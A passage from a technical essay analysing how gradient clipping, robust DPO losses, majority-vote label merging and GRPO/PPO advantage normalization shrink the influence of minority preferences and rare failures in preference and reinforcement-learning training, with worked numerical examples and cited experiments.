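Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 80% prefer A. Let $p$ be the model's probability that an annotator prefers A. Each label for A pushes the margin up with strength $1-p$, and each label for B pushes it down with strength $p$. Training settles where the pushes balance:

$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.80.$$

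At that point, the gradient from each dissenting label is four times as large as the gradient from each majority label, which exactly offsets there being a quarter as many dissenting labels.

Now clip each example's gradient on the reward margin at 0.5. The majority's pushes of about 0.2 are unaffected, while the dissenters' pushes fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The new balance is

$$0.8\,(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.875.$$

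With a threshold of 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.975. Full normalization makes every label push with strength 1, so the net push towards A is always $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and $p$ keeps rising towards 1 without settling.

Whole-batch clipping gives a very different result. If a batch contains 32 labels on this question and a fraction $f$ of them dissent, the average push on the margin is $(1-p) - f$. At $p = 0.80$, the size of this push exceeds 0.5 only if at least 23 of the 32 labels dissent, which happens in about one batch in three billion. Even a threshold of 0.1 hardly matters, because it reduces the push from batches with unusually many dissenters and batches with unusually few by similar amounts.

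| Norm control | Threshold on the margin | Final probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.80 |
| Whole-batch clipping, 32 labels | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Whole-batch clipping, 32 labels | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.1 | 0.975 |
| Per-example normalization | none | approaches 1 |

Training code clips the loss gradient with respect to the parameters rather than the margin. If the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters has length $L$, a threshold of $C$ on the parameter gradient corresponds to a threshold of $C/L$ on the margin gradient. $L is larger when the two responses are dissimilar, as a refusal and a compliant answer are, so per-example clipping would be strictest where annotators disagree about whether to refuse or comply.

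The whole-batch result also depends on all 32 labels being about the same question. A real batch may contain one label on the disputed pair and 31 pairs that the model has already learned, as some batches in the smaller Cantonese model's DPO run probably did. Whole-batch clipping then affects the disputed label like per-example clipping at $32C/L$. With $C = 1$ and $L = 320$, the threshold on the margin is 0.1, and the 80–20 split again ends up at 0.975.

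### From the mean to the majority

The 80–20 example follows a general rule in statistics. An estimate settles at the mean if each observation pulls it with a force proportional to its distance, and at the median, where equal numbers pull each way, if every observation pulls with the same force. With only two possible answers, the median is the majority's answer. Clipping lies between these cases, and a lower threshold moves the result closer to the majority's answer. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) interprets clipped gradient descent as a way of estimating the median gradient. The same rule explains why the 60–40 mixture in the earlier toy example collapsed to the larger group's value, and Zhao, Rehn and colleagues likewise describe the update as a majority vote.

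For a minority share $m$ and a threshold $c$ low enough to clip only the dissenters, the minority's final probability is

$$1 - p = \frac{c\,m}{1-m}.$$

At $c = 0.1$, a 40% minority ends up with 6.7%, a 20% minority with 2.5% and a 5% minority with 0.5%. The smallest groups lose the most in proportion, although the 40% group loses the most in absolute terms.

*High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2023) notes that clipped gradients, though biased, vary less from step to step. The bias here doesn't reverse any ranking, because the model prefers A at both 0.80 and 0.975, but it matters when somebody uses the size of the margin. For instance, a developer who sends contested requests to a human reviewer would want to review a question that splits annotators 80–20, but might reasonably skip one that appears to be 97.5% settled.

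### Dissent that looks like error

Moving towards the majority is the right thing to do if the dissenting labels are mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) shows why the labels alone can't settle this. If people truly prefer A with probability $P$, and a fraction $\eta$ of labels are flipped at random, DPO's best fit is

$$P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta.$$

The training data has the same 80–20 mix of labels whether annotators agree unanimously and 20% of the labels are flipped by mistake, or annotators split 80–20 and make no mistakes. A loss function that uses only the labeled pairs therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

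Knowing who gave each label can help to separate minority views from careless clicks. If the same annotators dissent on related questions, they probably hold a different view, whereas careless clicks should be scattered. But the standard preference pair doesn't record who labeled it.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, asked whether clipping handles real labeling mistakes well. They proved that, for a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to changing the loss so that it becomes linear once the model gets an example wrong by enough. A model trained with this loss still learns the majority's answer, but if the clipping threshold is very low, the loss is nearly linear everywhere and the model estimates probabilities poorly.

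They also proved that clipping doesn't, in general, make training robust to label noise. In their counterexample, a linear classifier can separate the clean data perfectly, but after random label flips, the best classifier trained with clipping does no better than guessing. Clipping limits a wrong label's influence on training, but that influence doesn't shrink as the label becomes less plausible.

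Their alternative limits only the part of the gradient that depends on how the loss changes with the predicted probability. An example's contribution to the gradient then shrinks towards zero if the model is confident that the example's label is wrong. They compared the methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), after giving some training images random wrong labels. For the clipping method, they clipped the gradient of the whole batch, with a threshold of 0.1.

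| Dataset | Corrupted labels | Standard loss | With clipping | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 40% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 66.6% | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 29.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% |

Clipping helped slightly on noisy MNIST and hurt on both photo datasets. Since it also hurt when all the labels were correct, much of the damage may come from steps that were too short. Menon and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't transfer directly to batches.

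The modified loss is much better at ignoring mistakes, but for the same reason it can erase the view of a small minority. With the threshold of 10 used on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a view on a disputed pair keeps its full share of the probability if at least 10% of annotators hold it, but loses that entire share if fewer than about 9% do.

### Robust versions of DPO

Several newer losses are meant to protect DPO from mislabelled pairs, and most do so by giving less weight to labels that are implausible under the model. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduced Hölder-DPO, whose loss is designed so that a label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes more implausible. The paper also proved that standard DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

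With the default setting, a pair's weight in the training loss is proportional to $\sigma(d)^2\,\sigma(-d)^2$. This weight is highest when the model is undecided and about 200 times lower at a margin of either 4 or −4. A badly misranked pair therefore gets as little weight as a thoroughly learned one, so rare pairs that the model still gets wrong lose the advantage that standard DPO gives them. In the 80–20 example, a label for A and a label for B always have equal weight, so the majority's choice ends up with all the probability, just as under full normalization.

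Hölder-DPO works well against random errors. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual set of conversations and trained an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time with Hölder-DPO and 58% with standard DPO. But every dissenting label in this test was an error the researchers had introduced. The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This assumption fails when annotators really split 80–20, because a correct model then gives each dissenting label a probability of 0.2.

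The distinction matters because the researchers also use the method to clean data. They applied it to Anthropic HH, a widely used set of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspect pairs improved later training. Among those pairs, they found many harmful requests for which both responses supplied information, and annotators had ranked these inconsistently. Some of those rankings were surely careless, but people can also disagree in good faith about which of two harmful answers is worse. Discarding the pairs would also remove examples of any unusual harms they contained.

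Other variants differ in how they discount labels:

- Robust DPO assumes a known flip rate $\epsilon$ and subtracts the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests rates of 0.05 to 0.2 and lists disagreement between annotators alongside mistakes as a form of noise.
- Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's weight by a power of the probability that the model gives to its label. As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a lower temperature tilts training more sharply towards pairs with which the model already agrees.
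- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The weight is zero when the estimate is 0.5, and above that the gradient can reverse, so the model learns the opposite of what the annotator chose.
- cDPO mixes in a small amount of the opposite label for every pair, which keeps the model from becoming too confident.
- *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) starts from the share of people who prefer each response and penalizes confidence when that share is close to one half.

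For the losses with a simple formula, the resting point of the 80–20 example is easy to calculate.

| Loss | Setting | Final probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | none | 0.80 |
| Robust DPO | assumed flip rate 0.1 | 0.875 |
| Robust DPO | assumed flip rate 0.2 | approaches 1 |
| Dr. DPO | temperature 2 | 0.94 |
| Dr. DPO | temperature 1 | approaches 1 |
| Hölder-DPO | default | approaches 1 |
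| cDPO | 10% opposite label | 0.74 |
| Public-health variant | robustness setting 0.01 | 0.76 |

Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.1 has exactly the same effect here as per-example clipping at 0.5. A developer who chooses one of the stronger settings can easily erase more of a minority view than ordinary clipping would. The last two losses move the estimate the other way, towards an even split, which protects the minority view but also preserves the influence of real labeling mistakes.

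Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips up to $K$ labels. Their defence removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could do the most damage, without identifying which ones the attacker changed. In their simplified model, a flip's potential impact depends only on how dissimilar the two responses are, so the defence doesn't single out dissenting labels. But if the responses in safety pairs are as dissimilar as Xie and colleagues found, it might remove a disproportionate number of comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer.

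Yang and colleagues separate the harm that the defence does to clean data from the harm that the attack still causes. They prove that, with $N$ pairs in total, the defence changes the average clean gradient by at most $4\beta K/N$. This bound gives much less assurance about rare cases than about the average. If one pair in a thousand concerns a particular harm, the defence could delete every such pair and change the average gradient by only a tiny amount.

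### What merging the votes loses

Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can remove much of a minority view before training starts. If each annotator independently dissents with probability 0.2, a panel of three reaches the dissenting verdict 10.4% of the time, a panel of five 5.8% and a panel of nine 2.0%. Unclipped training on the merged labels would therefore give the majority's answer a probability of about 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 respectively. A vote among three people distorts the 80/20 split more than per-example clipping at 0.5, and a vote among nine distorts it slightly more than clipping at 0.1. Whole-batch clipping, the usual kind, would need an unfavourable mix of pairs to have a comparable effect.

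Keeping every label avoids this loss, but a single reward model still has to merge the views. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result. Suppose group $u$ supplies a fraction $\eta_u$ of the labels and its members prefer response A with probability $p_u$. The reward model that fits the combined data best predicts the average

$$p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u,$$

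which matches no group exactly when the groups disagree. Under their assumptions, the distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit group $u$ is at least proportional to

$$\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u),$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. For two groups that differ from each other by the same amount, the bound is four times as large for a 20% group as for an 80% group. They derive a similar bound for the language model that trains on the shared reward. Better optimization can't remove this gap, because it exists even at the exact minimum of the loss.

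In the smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, trained with a single reward model, wrote very positive reviews, and the preference for brevity had little effect on them. The larger experiment involved training reward models for a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different tastes, and the ratio between the groups was varied.

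| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Moving from equal groups to a ratio of 2 to 1 lowered the reward model's accuracy for the minority by 21.6 points, and moving on to 10 to 1 lowered it by only 6.8 more. This makes sense because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, and a two-thirds majority is enough to decide that on a disputed pair. Clipping can therefore do little to lower this accuracy further, because a larger margin doesn't change the ranking once the majority has decided it.

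The annotator groups simulated with GPT-4 were probably more consistent than real ones, which made them easy to tell apart. Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly assigned each annotator to whichever of two reward models better fitted that person's labels, then retrained each model on its own annotators. After four rounds, they had grouped everyone correctly. The method relied on knowing which labels came from the same person. Real annotators differ in many ways at once, and the researchers cite evidence that preferences vary widely with race, ethnicity, age and gender, including DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversational AI.

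The step from scores to behaviour magnifies the majority's advantage further. At DPO's optimum, the odds that the model writes A instead of B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{d/\beta}.$$

An 80–20 split gives $e^d = 4$. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, training to this optimum without clipping would multiply the odds against B by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Per-example clipping at 0.5 would raise the factor to $7^{10}$, or about 280 million. Real fine-tuning usually stops well before this point, so the model may still write the minority's preferred response for a while. But if training does run that far, a model that began with no preference between the two responses would almost never write B, with or without clipping.

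## Clipping and normalization in reinforcement learning

Supervised and preference training go through a fixed dataset, so every rare example gets at least one chance to influence the model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so it can't learn from a failure it never produces. When a rare failure does appear, the usual normalization amplifies its influence. Ratio clipping, by contrast, slows the rise in probability of responses the model is currently unlikely to produce.

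### One round of training

PPO and GRPO both alternate between writing responses and learning from them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that a model could take several steps on the same samples without changing too much. A round of GRPO, the variant in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the code stores the probability of every token.
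2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. The code turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.
4. For each token, the code computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its stored one. The token then contributes $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$ to the quantity that training maximizes.
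5. The code averages these contributions, computes the gradient, shortens it if its norm exceeds a threshold, and passes it to the optimizer.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat on other parts of the same samples. Then the updated model writes new responses.

PPO differs mainly in step 3. It trains a second network to predict the reward, and the advantage measures how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction.

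Three kinds of norm control can therefore act in one run.

| Operation | What it rescales | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalization | all of a response's tokens | before the first step on a group |
| Ratio clipping | one token in one response | after the token's probability has moved past a limit |
| Gradient clipping | the whole update | when the batch norm exceeds the threshold |

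Gradient clipping in reinforcement learning applies to the whole batch's gradient and has the effects described earlier, though Adam may be less able to cancel it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, found that most gradient entries in its reinforcement learning were smaller than $10^{-14}$. Adam's usual epsilon of $10^{-8}$ would be far larger than these entries, so Adam would behave like plain gradient descent with very small steps and would no longer cancel a constant clip factor. *MiniMax-M1* used an epsilon of $10^{-15}$ instead.

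### Ratio clipping and unlikely tokens

The $\min$ in step 4 makes the limit one-sided. A token's gradient is zero once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ if its advantage is positive, or once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$ if its advantage is negative. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so training can still correct it.

Some limit on policy updates is useful when a model reuses its samples. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training averaged −0.39 with no limit and 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

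But a limit on the ratio allows very different absolute changes, depending on where the token starts.

| Stored probability | Reinforcement stops at, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Reinforcement stops at, $\epsilon = 0.28$ | Discouragement stops at, $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 |

A token with probability 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, while a token with probability 0.01 reaches it after gaining only 0.002. A token's probability can still pass the limit, because a single step can overshoot and updates from other examples can still move the token. The limit also resets each round, so a token that gained exactly 20% every round would rise from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 rounds.

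Suppose a model begins its reply to an unusual dangerous request with a refusal 1% of the time. Ratio clipping would slow the increase in refusals, but sampling would slow it more, because only 15% of groups of 16 replies would contain a refusal to reinforce.

How often the limit matters depends on how many steps the model takes per round. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model took one step after each round of sampling, when every ratio was still 1, so ratio clipping should have had no effect. However, many developers generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same model. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this on a 7-billion-parameter model. Before any training, the ratio was already off by more than 0.05, a quarter of the usual range, for 11.5% of sampled tokens. If the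 code uses the generating program's probabilities in the ratio, some tokens start closer to the limit than others only because the two programs differ.

### Raising the limit, or keeping the gradient

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open system for training a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with 16 steps per round. It reports that the model's responses to the same problem were becoming nearly identical. The tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, consistent with the arithmetic above. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 made the responses more varied.

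With the higher limit, the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, rose from 36 to 38. The gain is small, and because the developers added their techniques one after another, the higher limit might have had a larger or smaller effect by itself. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would push some tokens' probabilities to zero and narrow the range of responses. That concern seems weaker for harmful continuations, since a developer may be happy for their probability to reach zero.

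*MiniMax-M1* reports a more serious version of the problem. Words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, were rare and had low probabilities at the start. Their ratios jumped after the first step of a round, and clipping then removed them from the remaining steps. With 16 rounds of updates per batch of samples, they lost most of their influence. Raising the limit as DAPO had done didn't help enough.

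The developers replaced ratio clipping with a method called CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps the token's gradient:

$$\text{token's gradient} = \min(\rho,\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token})$$

When a token's ratio is 1.5 and its advantage $A$ is positive, PPO gives the token a weight of zero, while CISPO with a cap of 1.2 gives it a weight of $1.2A$. Lambert describes CISPO as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, without dropping any token. With the same base model as DAPO, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax also trained its next models with a version of CISPO.

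*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that the ratio also gives a small weight to good tokens whose probability has fallen. If a token in a well-rated response drops from 0.9 to 0.1 during a round, its weight is 1/9, just when it most needs reinforcing. CISPO has the same weakness because MiniMax put no effective lower bound on the ratio. In safety training, updates on common requests could lower the probability of a rare refusal before the round reached it, so the refusal would then get a small weight.

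The DAPO and CISPO results, both on maths tasks, show that ratio clipping can suppress rare reasoning words. The same arithmetic applies to a rare refusal, but neither comparison measured safety behaviour.

### Dividing by the spread

Advantage normalization works in the rare failure's favour. Take a group of 16 responses in which one is harmful and gets a reward of 0, while the other 15 get 1. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the harmful response has an advantage of

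$$\frac{0 - 0.9375}{0.242} = -3.87,$$

and each of the others has +0.26. Without the division, the harmful response would get −0.94 and each of the others +0.06.

How strongly the prompt as a whole pushes on the model is a separate matter. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of $G$ responses succeed, the first step's gradient for the prompt is exactly

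$$s\,(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and unsuccessful responses. Without the division, $s^2$ replaces $s$.

| Harmful responses out of 16 | Advantage, harmful | Advantage, safe | Prompt's push, with division | Prompt's push, without |
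|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | −0.26 | +3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language guide to reinforcement learning, uses a group split 7–1 to argue that GRPO responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided. This is true of the single odd response, whose advantage is 2.65 in size, but not of the prompt as a whole, because the other seven responses have advantages of only 0.38. The average size is 0.66, compared with 1 in an even split. In the table, a prompt with one failure in 16 has about half the weight of an evenly split prompt, up from about a quarter without division by the group's standard deviation.

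The division also discards information about severity. If a developer decides that this harm is far worse than others and changes its reward from 0 to −10, the mean and standard deviation change too, and the advantages are still −3.87 and +0.26. Without the division, the harmful response's advantage would go from −0.94 to −10.3. When safety is the only reward and each response either passes or fails, a GRPO developer can't make one prompt's failures count for more by raising the penalty.

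Some developers want normalization to equalize the influence of different prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trained an image generator to avoid unsafe pictures. Ordinary prompts earned rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit unsafe prompts earned less than 0.08. The paper argues that without group normalization, the unsafe prompts would dominate the gradient and cause over-correction. The run also clipped gradient norms at 1.0, and the norms stayed stable except in a variant trained only on penalties. The trade-off is that equalizing the prompts protects small signals from large ones but also limits the safety signal's effect on ordinary behaviour.

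### The case for removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that GRPO should not divide by the group's standard deviation, which is computed separately for each question. Developers want to raise the average reward over all questions, and the paper argues that this division changes that objective by giving extra weight, for no principled reason, to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Normalizing over a whole batch, which is common in reinforcement learning, avoids this because every question has the same divisor.

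Bay and Yearick note that Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had already worked out the altered objective. With large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of $p$. A small improvement on a prompt with a 5% failure rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a prompt with a 50% failure rate.

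If rare failures matter more than their frequency suggests, that extra weight may be desirable. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter, in groups of eight. After 150 steps, the success rate on the quarter of prompts that started hardest was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. Removing the division also shrinks every prompt's update, which may explain part of the gap. Unlike prompts in a language model, the simulated prompts shared no parameters, so progress on one could not help or hurt another.

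Dr. GRPO, a version by Liu, Chen and colleagues, also removes GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length. That division gives a long bad response a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could matter as much for safety as dividing by the spread. If the harmful response in the group of 16 has 1,000 tokens and a refusal has 100, their advantages are about −0.0039 and +0.0026 per token. The harmful response's advantage is 15 times as large as the refusal's overall, but only 1.5 times as large per token.

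Dr. GRPO kept maths performance while producing shorter wrong answers, but it makes both changes, so that result is little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread. Tests that isolate this division have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to state how confident it really was, and removing the division raised its scores by 0.06 on average. In a test with two rewards, described below, removing the division made training fail on one of the rewards.

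### Failures that never appear

All of this applies only to groups that contain both good and bad responses. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, with or without the division. When each response fails with probability $q$, this happens in a fraction $q^G + (1-q)^G$ of groups of size $G$.

A failure with a probability of 0.1% appears in $1 - 0.999^{16} = 1.6\%$ of groups of 16 sampled responses. If training visits the prompt three times, the chance of sampling the failure at least once is under 5%. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which raise the chance per visit to 6.2%.

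Bay and Yearick's formula gives the average push per visit if we assume that good and bad responses differ by the same amount on every prompt. The table compares the push at each failure rate with the push on a prompt that the model fails half the time.

| Failure rate | Groups of 16 with a failure | Average push, with division | Average push, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly all | 100% | 100% |
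| 5% | 56% | 32% | 19% |
| 1% | 15% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Dividing by the spread doubles the push in the bottom row, while lowering the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the push by a factor of 40. For very rare failures, then, the choice of normalization matters much less than whether the failure shows up.

If all failures are equally bad, it is reasonable for a rare one to have a small average effect on training, because it lowers average reward only slightly. The small effect becomes a problem when the rare failure is much worse than the common ones and the reward or the normalization doesn't reflect that.

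Groups that contain the failure also overstate how often it occurs. A failure that occurs 0.1% of the time makes up at least 6% of any group of 16 in which it appears. Without division by the spread of the group's rewards, safe responses in a group with one failure get an advantage of +0.06, although +0.001 would be accurate. The failure's own advantage is nearly right, at −0.94 instead of −0.999. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread rescales errors of this kind without removing them.

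DAPO discards groups that give no signal and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This step raised its AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any technique in the project. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, this filter nearly always removes very hard and very easy prompts, which biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty. However, the discarded groups had zero advantages, so keeping them would have taught the model nothing about the failure. The signal is lost when the model generates its 16 responses, so developers have to fix the problem by changing how they choose prompts and samples.

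### When the model almost always fails

GRPO can also lack a learning signal when safe responses are rare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models with GRPO on harmful prompts, rewarding each response for being safe. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe. GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group, just as it gets none from a group in which every response is safe.

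Training on these prompts can still change the model, even when the advantages are all zero. GRPO runs often include an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses, and a penalty for moving far from the original model, and only these two terms then remain. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model can reach only unsafe responses, the two terms together spread its probability more evenly over them. In their runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common and became more diverse.

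On an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the average safety error from 19.6% to 15.5%. This measure averages the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the rate of needless refusals on a fourth. A method that combined GRPO with safe reference answers and several other changes lowered it to 1.9%. The reference answers give the model a safe target even when all its own responses are unsafe, but the other changes also contributed to the gain.

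This is direct evidence that GRPO can lose the safety signal, but it concerns harmful prompts on which the model usually fails. The benchmarks don't separate common harms from unusual ones, so the experiment can't show how GRPO treats a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

### When safety and quality share a score

Developers often want a response to meet several goals at once, and the simplest approach is to add the rewards for each goal and normalize the total. This can make a rare safety failure hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in quality.

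Return to the group of 16 with one harmful response, and add a quality score to each safety reward. If quality has a standard deviation of $s_q$ within the group and the harmful response is of average quality, its advantage is

$$A = \frac{-0.9375}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + 0.0586}},$$

where 0.0586 is the variance of the safety reward.

| Spread of quality scores | Harmful response, normalized jointly | Safety part, normalized separately |
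|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.87 | −3.87 |
| 0.5 | −1.69 | −3.87 |
| 1 | −0.91 | −3.87 |
| 2 | −0.47 | −3.87 |

With a quality spread of 2, the harmful response has only an eighth of the advantage it would have if safety were the only reward. Its advantage could even be positive, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question may score well on quality. If its quality score is 2 points above the group's average, its total is 1.06 above average and its advantage is about +0.54, so training makes the harmful response more likely. Removing the division wouldn't help, because the total would still be above average. A larger safety penalty would help, unlike in the example with only a safety reward.

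*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then rescaling over the whole batch so that the total doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Before the rescaling, the detailed harmful answer would get +1 for quality and −3.87 for safety, totaling −2.87. This method penalizes a violation more strongly the rarer it is within a group.

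The experiments covered tool calling, maths and coding, and none used a safety reward. The tool-calling task is the closest analogue because it combined a correctness score from −3 to 3 with a 0-or-1 check of the output format. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
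| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The arithmetic above doesn't explain the 0%, because removing the division doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training. It at least shows that a small yes-or-no reward can disappear entirely while the larger score looks healthy.

Normalizing each reward separately doesn't resolve a direct conflict between them. Suppose a group has two harmful answers that each score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and one refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. All three totals are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues cite this pattern of rewards as one where GDPO recovers the difference. But with equal weights, each harmful answer gets +0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, and the refusal gets −1.41 and +1.41, so every response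 still totals zero. To favor the refusal, a developer would have to weight safety more heavily or count helpfulness only when the response is safe.

Their maths experiments suggest that rewarding short answers only when they are correct is more dependable than lowering the weight of the length reward. They first rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model separately for correct answers and for short ones, and the model tended to maximize the length reward, which was easier. Cutting that reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

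In Chen and colleagues' safety comparison, GDPO did no better than GRPO, with an average safety error of 16.1% against 15.5%, probably because so many of their groups were entirely unsafe. If all eight responses in a group fail the safety check, they all get the same safety reward, and normalizing that reward separately still gives zero.

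## What language-model experiments show about learning from rare examples

Arithmetic can show when clipping would give a rare case less weight, but not how much less a language model would then learn from it. The experiment that comes closest to measuring this is about privacy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) asked how many times an email address or phone number must appear in fine-tuning data before the fine-tuned model will reproduce it, and whether clipping changes that number.

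### Private values repeated 1 to 50 times

Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. Each planted example trained the model to produce one of these values from the text leading up to it. Of the 800 values, 200 appeared once, and the rest appeared 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Another 75,000 examples taught three ordinary tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding personal information in a passage. A value that appeared 10 times was in about one of every 8,300 training examples.

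The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters in three ways. One version had no per-example clipping and no noise, one clipped each example's gradient to a norm of 1, and one used DP-SGD with $\epsilon = 5$. All three used AdamW, the same learning rate, batches of 64 and three passes through the data. To test each model, they gave it the text before a value and counted the value as recovered if it appeared in the output. The table shows the share of values recovered, averaged over three random seeds.

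| Model | Per-example clipping | 5 repetitions | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | no | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | yes | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
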